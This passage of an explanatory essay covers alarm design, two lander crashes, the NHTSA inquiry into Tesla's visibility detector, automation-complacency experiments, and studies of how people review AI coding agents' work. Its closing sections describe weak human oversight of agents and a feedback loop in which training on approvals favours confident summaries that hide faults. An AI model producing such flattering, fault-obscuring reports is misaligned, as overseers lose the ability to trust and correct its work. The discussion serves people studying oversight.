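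When alarms go to a person, false alarms also reduce that person's trust in them. Someone supervising 100 of these systems at the middle setting would get an alarm about every nine hours and a real one about every 100 hours. After finding nothing wrong ten times, the supervisor has good reason to expect nothing the next time. Because real alarms look the same as false ones, the supervisor may check a real one more slowly or not at all.

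By contrast, the absence of an alarm is highly reliable if the figures are right. The chance that a fault has occurred in the past hour without setting off the alarm is about one in a million. But this holds only if the detector is working and the 99% detection rate applies to the kind of fault that has occurred.

Designers can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold if they require the residual to stay above it for some time. If two hourly checks in a row must fail, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the next, false alarms fall to one in a million hours and about 99% of alarms are real. Waiting for the second check delays the alarm by an hour. The method also fails when a disturbance lasts through both checks, as sun glare can. Designers have to choose a duration that suits the sensor, and their first choice may be wrong. Bajwa notes that sensor noise repeatedly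 sent NASA's Kepler space telescope into a protective mode when nothing was wrong.

### Two landers and two wrong responses to a disagreement

A large residual shows that the measurement or the prediction is wrong, but not which one. Somebody has to decide in advance how the system will respond. On two landers, the software detected a real disagreement and then followed a rule that led to a crash.

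The first was Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars. Its parachute opened on 19 October 2016 at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reconstructs what followed in *EXOMARS 2016*, the public version of the official inquiry's report.

As the parachute filled, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor set a flag to indicate this. While the flag was on, the guidance software treated the lander as turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, showing it almost upside down. The swinging soon died away, and the lander was actually hanging within about three degrees of upright.

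The radar altimeter came on 56 seconds after the parachute opened and measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this distance into an altitude using the estimated orientation:

altitude = radar distance × cosine of the angle from vertical

The cosine is close to 1 for an upright lander, so the altitude roughly equals the distance. At 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

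A consistency check compared the radar data with the estimates from the rotation and acceleration sensors, and it failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that only a radar fault could make the check fail. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so the software used the radar data anyway, along with the wrong orientation. A failed check could only delay the use of the radar data.

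Because its estimated altitude was negative, Schiaparelli's software released the parachute 76 seconds before the planned touchdown. It then fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The rule for switching them off used the lander's total energy, which appeared very low because of the large negative altitude. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

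The inquiry found no sign that the rotation sensor had malfunctioned, and its readings matched the lander's real motion. But its flag stayed on longer than the 15 milliseconds the team expected, and nobody had measured the duration when accepting the sensor from its supplier. The landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds. The inquiry also believed that the lander could have landed even after the orientation error, because the radar could have helped correct it. The software estimated that the lander was upside down, but it already had evidence that this was impossible, because an upside-down lander could not have received radar echoes from the ground.

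Tolker-Nielsen lists simple checks for future landers. The altitude must never be negative, for example, and it must not change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. Software could also compare the readings with the planned descent timeline.

Six and a half years later, the Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lander on the Moon after the lander's software did almost the opposite. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres up on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. As it passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, the measured altitude rose sharply. The measurement was correct, but it differed from the software's own estimate by more than the permitted amount, so a filter classed the sensor as faulty and blocked its readings from then on, according to ispace (2023). SpaceNews identifies the sensor as a laser rangefinder.

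The lander slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned, but about 5 kilometres too high. By then its software estimated its altitude as zero. The lander continued down slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell to the surface.

The company had included the filter to protect the lander from a faulty altimeter. It had then changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the route. The threshold was therefore based on an assumption about the ground that was no longer true.

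On both landers, the altimeter was right and the software's altitude estimate was wrong. A rule to trust the altimeter would probably have saved Hakuto-R, but Schiaparelli's software did use its altimeter and still got the altitude wrong. The rule would also have left Hakuto-R unprotected if its altimeter had broken, which was the fault ispace had planned for.

The checks that the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended are not equally safe. A lander's height above the ground can't be negative on any terrain, so checking for a negative height is safe everywhere. Whether a limit on sudden changes is safe depends on the terrain. On Hakuto-R, such a limit could have rejected the same correct reading that the filter rejected.

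A better rule is to look for more evidence before discarding either source. For Schiaparelli, the time remaining until touchdown would have shown that a negative altitude was absurd. The Hakuto-R software could have kept comparing the rangefinder readings with the lander's speed after the jump. If the readings then fell at the rate the lander was descending, the sensor was probably working and the ground had dropped away. Even after the planned landing time, continued descent would have shown that the lander was not on the surface.

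Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, speculates about machines that give their own inferences more weight than sensor data, and calls this fault "solipsism". Hakuto-R's filter fits the description, but the psychological term obscures the fact that engineers chose, long before the descent, which source the software would discard. A reviewer could have questioned that choice.

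### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Predictions from physics work well for altitude and speed. They are much less useful for camera images, because no equation gives the correct picture. Software that interprets images usually relies on a learned model, trained on many examples. The model gives an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in its training, and that answer may look as confident as usual.

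Engineers can therefore add out-of-distribution detection, which estimates how far an input lies outside the training data. One approach measures how different the input is from the training examples. Another trains several models and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Both produce a score that sets off an alarm when it crosses a threshold, so the arithmetic of false alarms applies here too. A car of an unusual colour may set off the alarm even though the system can handle it.

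The more serious weakness is that a detector can miss an input whose only important difference from familiar data is one it doesn't measure. Several models trained on the same data may also make the same mistake, which is another common-cause failure. Atkinson adds that a system near the limits of its competence can become overconfident in its conclusions and discard new data that would have corrected them.

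Engineers can instead train a detector to recognise particular problems, such as fog or a dirty lens. Such a detector is likely to work better for conditions in its training examples, but there is no reason to expect it to recognise others. If it uses the same camera as the driving software, whatever degrades the image also degrades the evidence that something is wrong.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility detector

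US regulators are investigating a detector of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a supervised driver assistance system that observes the road only with cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and developed software to detect when poor visibility was impairing the cameras and to warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one of these, in November 2023, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the CarComplaints article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one.

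In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation (2026). A warning just before impact gives a driver far less than the few seconds usually needed to take over.

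Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, a day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it. When NHTSA published this estimate, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this phase, raises concerns about both the original and updated detectors and lists six more recent incidents for study. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall.

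Nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails. NHTSA selected them because they were crashes in poor visibility, and it has not published how many miles cars drove with FSD in such conditions or how often the detector gave a useful warning. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes. The crashes are better evidence of how the detector fails, since late or missing warnings recur across them.

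Tesla says publicly that FSD copes with these conditions. In April 2025 it told investors that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminated degradation from glare. It has advertised that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD could operate in all conditions. On its website, however, Tesla tells drivers that they must supervise actively and that FSD does not make the car autonomous. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News' request for comment on the upgrade, according to *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

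These positions are hard to reconcile. A driver who believes the advertising has less reason to watch for fog or glare, and if the detector then gives no alert, nothing else in the car warns the driver that the cameras' view is degraded. NHTSA similarly notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for most of the figures needed to judge the detector, including its thresholds, its counts of correct and false detections, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. Tesla must also state how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. From those two intervals, an assessor could work out how much time the driver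 has left to respond.

The letter also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes made the visibility detector miss more real cases. On the same day, NHTSA closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If unnecessary braking does little harm, Tesla has room to make the detector more sensitive, though NHTSA's decision does not establish that such braking is always harmless.

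In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. Quieter alerts are less annoying when many are false, but they are easier to miss. A driver looking at the road through glare may not notice a yellow message on a screen.

NHTSA has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, though the title alone proves little. Radar does not depend on visible light, so adding it would reduce the risk that glare or fog impairs all the sensors at once. The system would still need a good rule for when the radar and the cameras disagree, as the two landers showed.

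Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and the changes to reduce false braking. By early December 2026 NHTSA had announced no recall, closure or finding of a defect.

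## How well people notice the failures of a system they supervise

When a system's own checks miss a fault, a supervisor may be the only one who can catch it. Psychologists have measured how often supervisors notice failures by giving people an automated system to oversee, making it fail without warning, and counting the failures they report. People reported between about a third and nearly all of the failures, depending largely on what else they had to do.

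### Watching one task while doing two others

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that relying on automation makes people miss its failures. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple computer flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants did three tasks at once during four 30-minute sessions: manually keeping a drifting marker on target, manually managing the fuel, and watching the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automated routine dealt with most of the malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

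The automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either about 88% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. People with the constant routine caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people with the changing routine. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions, and varying the routine's reliability made no difference.

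Later work from the same laboratory added a comparison without automation. In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of this research for the MITRE Corporation, Gawron (2019) reports that people who watched the gauges unaided while doing the other two tasks detected 70% of engine malfunctions. With the automated routine, they detected fewer than 40% of the malfunctions it missed. Pilots detected fewer than 60%, so professional experience did not remove the problem.

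Malfunctions came often in these experiments, whereas a good autopilot may work for months between failures. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People were less likely to catch the failure if it came in the last ten minutes rather than the first ten, or if they had other tasks besides watching the gauges.

De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested how twenty people responded to a single failure on a simulated automated highway, where cars kept their own distance in a close-packed line. When the system failed, drivers had to take over the speed control to avoid ending up ten centimetres behind the car in front. Only half did, and with so few people, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between a quarter and three-quarters. It is also unclear whether the other half failed to notice, because participants rated the emergency as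 the riskiest part of the experiment. Some may have seen the gap closing and waited for the car to correct it, which would be automation bias rather than complacency.

How well people notice a failure also depends on how it looks. In a 1968 simulator study of autopilot failures during landing approaches, described by Gawron, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. When an autopilot stops, the aircraft keeps flying much as before, at least for a while. In a 1997 study, all 24 pilots responded to a runaway roll within five seconds, but they took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond to a slow drift in the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude.

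### Experiments that found no harm

Some early studies found no such effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people monitor simulated air traffic for two hours, some with a computer aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, and both times the people who had it caught the conflict about as well as those working without it. But monitoring was the only task for both groups, so the result agrees with the single-task condition of the 1993 experiment.

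In a 1977 study, Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility, flying some axes by hand and leaving others to the autopilot. The pilots detected every failure in the axes the autopilot controlled, but they missed some in the axes they flew themselves and took longer to detect the rest. Kessel and Wickens later found the opposite in simpler experiments, in which people followed a moving target on a screen. Those who steered by hand detected changes in the system's behaviour faster and more accurately than those who watched a computer steer.

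Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right, because controlling a system helps people detect its failures only if the controls give them useful clues and they have attention to spare. Otherwise, controlling uses up attention that they need for detection. This fits the results, since landing in zero visibility takes far more effort than following a target, but none of the work that Gawron reviews had tested it directly. It is also unclear which clues are useful. Kessel and Wickens thought that people feel a change through the joystick, but detection did not get worse when they removed the stick's resistance.

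Studies of drivers also disagree. *Behavioural impacts of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Brookhuis, de Waard and Janssen, 2001) describes an experiment in which people using a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead kept to their lane less well and failed to give way more often. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on cars that steer and control their own speed as mixed. Some of the studies it reviews found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

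### Why attention moves away, and why practice doesn't bring it back

The contrast between one task and three suggests that people miss failures mainly because other tasks compete for their attention, rather than because they are lazy. The marker drifts off target as soon as someone stops steering it, but usually nothing happens when they stop checking gauges that a routine is already watching. A person with too much to do will therefore shift attention from the gauges to the manual tasks, which usually improves the overall result. People had a reason to keep checking the gauges when the routine's reliability varied over time.

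Reports from working pilots fit this account. Jones and Endsley analysed 143 incident reports filed between 1986 and 1992 (summarised in Gawron, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, 2019). Pilots had failed to monitor most often because another task distracted them, and less often because they relied too much on automation. But pilots write these reports themselves, and may find it easier to admit to being busy than to having trusted a machine too much.

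People miss failures partly because other work competes for their attention, but also because their attention fades when nothing happens, as Bainbridge pointed out. In Molloy and Parasuraman's later study, participants became less likely to catch the failure as the session went on, even though their workload had not increased.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. According to the attention account, practice teaches people to check less because each uneventful hour with a reliable system is further evidence that checking it is a waste of effort. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. People told to watch more carefully have to take attention from a task whose neglect will show immediately and give it to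 monitoring, whose neglect probably won't. Training that includes failures is different because it changes what people expect of the system.

Even an evident failure may not change how people behave. Riley let pilots choose whether to use an automated aid for a simple sorting task, and a third of them kept using it the whole time it was failing.

People also differ in how well they supervise automation. In a NASA study of 40 students, those who scored high on a questionnaire about trust in machines were worse at monitoring the automated system and at steering the marker by hand. The steering result is odd if the questionnaire measures only an attitude to automation. Trust scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday slips, such as overlooking road signs. The trust questionnaire may therefore largely measure how easily people are distracted, and an employer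 could not safely use it to select supervisors.

### Noticing a gradual decline

A system can also get slightly worse without failing outright, as when a camera lens gets dirty. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined how large such a decline has to be before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. It then judged another 100 screens, and its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each judgement and pressed a button when they thought the aid had become less reliable overall.

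From the researchers' fitted model, one can work out how likely a typical participant was to have pressed the button by the hundredth screen:

| Actual drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People were less likely to report a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% than one from 75% to 70%, although the first should be easier to spot. It raises errors by half, from 10 to 15 per 100 screens, while the second raises them by only a fifth, from 25 to 30. Tan and colleagues think a good early record makes people treat the first extra errors as chance.

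But the top row shows a benefit of that caution. When the aid had not declined, people whose aid had started at 75% still reported a decline almost a third of the time. Those who started with the better aid were less ready to report a decline and made this mistake much less often. As with an alarm threshold, the right balance between missed declines and false reports depends on how much harm each does.

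Detection was also slow. After 20 screens, only about one participant in seven had reported a 10-point drop in the aid's accuracy, and it took about 40 screens for half the participants to report it. An aid that had fallen from 90% to 80% would make about eight wrong judgements in 40 screens. Participants checked every judgement and knew that a decline was possible. A supervisor who checks one output in ten would see the same number of errors only after roughly ten times as many outputs.

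### When a more reliable system is safer

If people miss more failures as a system improves, the improvement may not make the whole arrangement safer. The quantity that matters is:

unhandled failures = the system's failures × the share that people miss

We can make a rough calculation per 100 engine malfunctions from the gauge-watching experiments if we use the 70% detection rate for people without automation and assume that the 33% rate held for both the better and the worse constant routine.

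| Automated routine | Malfunctions left to the person | Share the person misses | Unhandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Always catches 56% | 44 | 67% | 29 |
| Always catches 88% | 12 or 13 | 67% | 8 |
| Switches between 56% and 88% | 28 | 18% | 5 |

A good routine with an inattentive supervisor left far fewer malfunctions unhandled than an attentive person working alone. So complacency did not cancel the benefit of the better routine, though it cancelled nearly all the benefit of the worse one. In the last two rows, the switching routine missed more than twice as many malfunctions as the good constant one, yet fewer went unhandled because people kept watching.

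The same calculation applies to upgrades. Suppose a fleet of machines fails 1,000 times a year and supervisors miss 18% of the failures, leaving 180 unhandled. Engineers then cut the failures to 300 a year, but supervisors, who now see few of them, miss 67%. That leaves 201 unhandled, so the more reliable fleet is less safe. If the engineers had cut the failures to 100, only 67 would go unhandled. Because the missed share rises by a factor of about 3.7, the upgrade helps only if the number of failures falls by more than that factor.

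The harm from complacency is limited, because supervisors cannot miss more failures than occur. In this example, any upgrade that brings the total below 180 failures makes the fleet safer even if the supervisors stop watching altogether. If they had been missing 67% of failures before the upgrade, cutting failures by just over a third would guarantee an improvement. Complacency can therefore reverse the benefit of an upgrade only if the supervisors were catching a good share of failures beforehand and the upgrade is modest.

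The calculation treats all failures as equally harmful. Engineers tend to fix common and well-understood failures first, so those that remain may be stranger and harder to recover from. If the 100 remaining failures were on average three times as harmful, the 67 unhandled ones would do as much damage as 201 of the old kind, cancelling the gain. The same would happen if owners used the better system for three times as many hours, unless the extra hours replaced something more dangerous. A failure that someone notices too late to act on also counts as missed.

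An assessor told that supervisors will catch 95% of failures should ask who measured this figure, how long the people tested had been watching and what else they were doing. If the figure comes from a short test in which people expected failures, the real one is probably lower.

### Whether complacency explains anything

Sidney Dekker, who with Lützhöft had criticised the investigation of the Royal Majesty, thinks the word "complacency" is part of the problem. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) call complacency a folk model, an everyday idea presented as a scientific one, and make three objections to such models. Folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, nobody can prove them wrong, and people apply them to situations they were never meant to describe.

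The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from American pilots and controllers, has used a definition of complacency that Gawron quotes as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order. Investigators cannot measure a dead pilot's self-satisfaction, so they usually infer it from the fact that the pilot missed something, then use it to explain why the pilot missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than infer their states of mind.

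Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure such concepts through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can support the measurements with computational models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, so they do more than rename a good or bad result, and that evidence can count against them. But they defended three concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. Even if that defence succeeds, it does not necessarily apply to complacency.

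The experiments are a better reply in the case of complacency. The 1993 experiment tested both parts of the claim that people monitor reliable automation poorly when they are busy and well when they are not, and that claim could easily have turned out to be false. However, the experiment measured how many failures people detected, not how often they looked at the gauges, and the paper's title has "complacency" in quotation marks.

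The critics' objection therefore applies to many accident reports but not to the best experiments. Their proposal to concentrate on what people do is also useful to designers. Designers can learn more from a log that compares how often a supervisor opened the second display with how often the procedure required it than from a judgment of the supervisor's attitude.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating people's variability as a defect to train or automate away, because complex systems work only when people adapt to what the designers did not foresee. One of their examples is a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitor before every heart operation so that they could follow the patient's blood pressure. This is a useful correction to the experiments on missed failures, which seldom measure the problems people put right, though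 it doesn't make the missed failures less dangerous.

### Whether more automation always means a harder fall

The second dispute is about how far to automate. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work or takes on later stages of it, for example by choosing an action instead of only presenting information. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they performed worse and knew less about what was happening when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

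Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and did not find it. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they explain this by arguing that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. If so, researchers cannot use patterns found in simple tasks to predict what will happen in a control room, and should build their principles from observations of complex work.

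In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment's simulation, measures and results could not support such a strong conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), accused their critics of a misrepresentation, and remained sceptical.

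The lumberjack effect is hard to test fairly in a control room. The automation has to help noticeably in normal running, or people have no reason to rely on it. It then has to fail, preferably when the operators don't expect it, which is difficult because professionals in a simulator know that someone has planned problems for them. Crews are also few and their scenarios long, so chance differences between crews can hide a real effect. A null result from a control room is therefore weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist, though it is stronger evidence against applying an effect size measured in a laboratory to a power station.

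The disagreement resembles the one between Ephrath and Curry's landing pilots and Kessel and Wickens's target-followers some 40 years earlier. In both cases, professionals in a realistic simulator did no worse with automation, while people doing simpler tasks did. Professionals may have better strategies for dividing their attention, or a realistic simulator may offer more clues that something is wrong. But expertise and realism don't reliably prevent missed failures. The pilots in the gauge-watching task missed more than 40% of the failures, and the crew of the Royal Majesty missed the fault for a day and a half despite having real instruments and lights to check.

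A high degree of automation can warn a designer that operators may miss failures, but it is less useful for estimating how many they will miss. If a system both selects actions and carries them out, designers should test how well its own operators notice unexpected failures before relying on them as a backup.

### Losing the skill to respond

Noticing a failure is not enough if the supervisor can no longer do the job by hand. Loss of skill is a separate problem from complacency. It can affect someone who is watching closely, and it builds up over months or years instead of minutes. It adds a term to the earlier calculation:

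unhandled share = 1 − (share noticed × share then handled correctly)

If supervisors notice 82% of failures and handle 90% of those correctly, they miss or mishandle about 26% of all failures. If their skill fades and they correctly handle only 75% of the failures they notice, that share rises to about 39%, even if they still notice 82%.

For a long time, the evidence from working professionals was mostly self-reported. In a 1991 survey cited by Brookhuis and colleagues, pilots said that automation had reduced their workload but harmed their flying skills, and that they needed to fly part of every trip by hand to maintain those skills. Pilots are well placed to notice this decline, but their impressions do not show how much worse they fly.

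Gawron describes an experiment with 30 maritime students. Some used a system that diagnosed faults for them, and others used one that gave the same advice but made them enter the relevant values themselves. Students took more wrong actions while using the fully automatic system. After the experimenters removed both systems, the students who had entered the values approached problems in a more structured way. Because the students were still learning, the automatic system may have kept them from acquiring a skill rather than eroded one they already had.

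The first substantial evidence from experienced doctors came in 2025, from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the drop, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients that they would have found before.

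The AI may not have caused the decline. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, and they compared different patients in the two periods. The centres may also have been busier in the second period, or doctors may have used the AI for patients in whom they expected to find more. Three months is a short time for doctors who had each performed thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to the AI pointing things out and searched less thoroughly without it. That would be closer to complacency than to a lost skill, and it might disappear sooner once the doctors went back to working unaided.

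A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI and recording where they look and what they find. Doctors who look in the right places but fail to recognise an adenoma need practice in recognition, while those who no longer look there need a reason to search. Either way, if a hospital's AI system goes down for a day, the doctors who take over may do worse than they did before the hospital bought it, so the hospital cannot use their old detection rate to judge how safe its fallback is.

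## Keeping supervisors able to intervene

To keep supervisors attentive and their skills fresh, designers can reduce their competing tasks, hand control back to them from time to time, deliberately introduce failures, monitor attention, improve displays, rotate supervisors and schedule manual practice. Supervisors of AI agents need this help as much as pilots do, because recent studies have found that people often approve an agent's work without examining it properly.

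### How closely people review an AI agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others. In the last two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect, such as ignoring refunds in a billing task instead of subtracting them. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

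Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A targeted check produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise what the evidence meant. To catch the billing error with a test, someone had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero.

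Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen their earlier results. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks were relevant. Feedback on missed defects may therefore help supervisors, though practice could explain some of the gain, and one participant had begun to suspect a trap.

Data from the AI developer Anthropic also suggest weak review. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

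A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But many users have chosen to see fewer requests or none. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* reports that this share rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session.

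Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, though the people who reached that many may also have been those who clicked through fastest. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so professionals guarding their own systems may do better. The result also supported Anthropic's argument for replacing manual approval with an automated check.

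The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. Of the 116 that it let through, the testers refused only six. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. The testers and the check therefore tended to miss the same commands, so adding human approval to the automated check would have helped even less than one would expect from the 13.6%.

### Whether supervising agents wears supervisors down

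*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that poor review will get worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. They respond by taking shortcuts, such as treating fluent text as correct. The paper also applies Bainbridge's point about fading skill to these users, who get less practice at looking for evidence and diagnosing problems.

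Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results, which may create a feedback loop. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour such summaries, and later users will find it harder to notice faults.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.
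- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but explanations can be wrong and take attention to read. A better screen also does nothing about long sessions or a reviewer who lacks the necessary expertise.
- **Better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws require supervision now, and that training on human preferences relies on approvals from the same inattentive people.

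The second reply is the strongest. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some participants had the revealing output on their screens and still misread it.

The evidence that supervising itself causes a lasting decline in skill is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or relies on self-reports. Dissanayake and colleagues found no relation between experience with AI agents and success at fixing silent defects, though a single session with 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline. Success did rise with programming skill, from 17% of silent defects fixed by beginners to 39% by intermediate programmers and 57% by advanced ones. If supervisors do lose skill, they will probably catch fewer faults, but only a study that follows them for months can show whether they lose it, and the Polish colonoscopy results are a reason to run one.

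### Lighter workload, manual control and practice

Reducing competing work has the best experimental support, because people in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task. But an AI agent's user has other work to do, and the agent's requests add to it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest specifying what the agent may do without approval, using software for checks that need no judgement, and having the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together.

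Claude Code users' responses give some support for asking supervisors fewer, larger questions. They reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan simply because another would be better. With fewer questions, the agent does more before anyone looks, so designers should group only actions that a person can undo. Reducing the supervisor's workload too far also brings back Bainbridge's problem of watching a screen on which nothing happens.

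With periodic return to manual control, the system hands the task back to the supervisor on a schedule, while everything is working. The supervisor then has to learn the current state and has a reason to keep following it. The indirect evidence is that people kept watching when the automated routine's reliability changed every ten minutes. Returning control this way slows the work, may cause more errors, and adds handovers that can themselves go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people alternate between doing a task with an agent and without one, but they don't test it.

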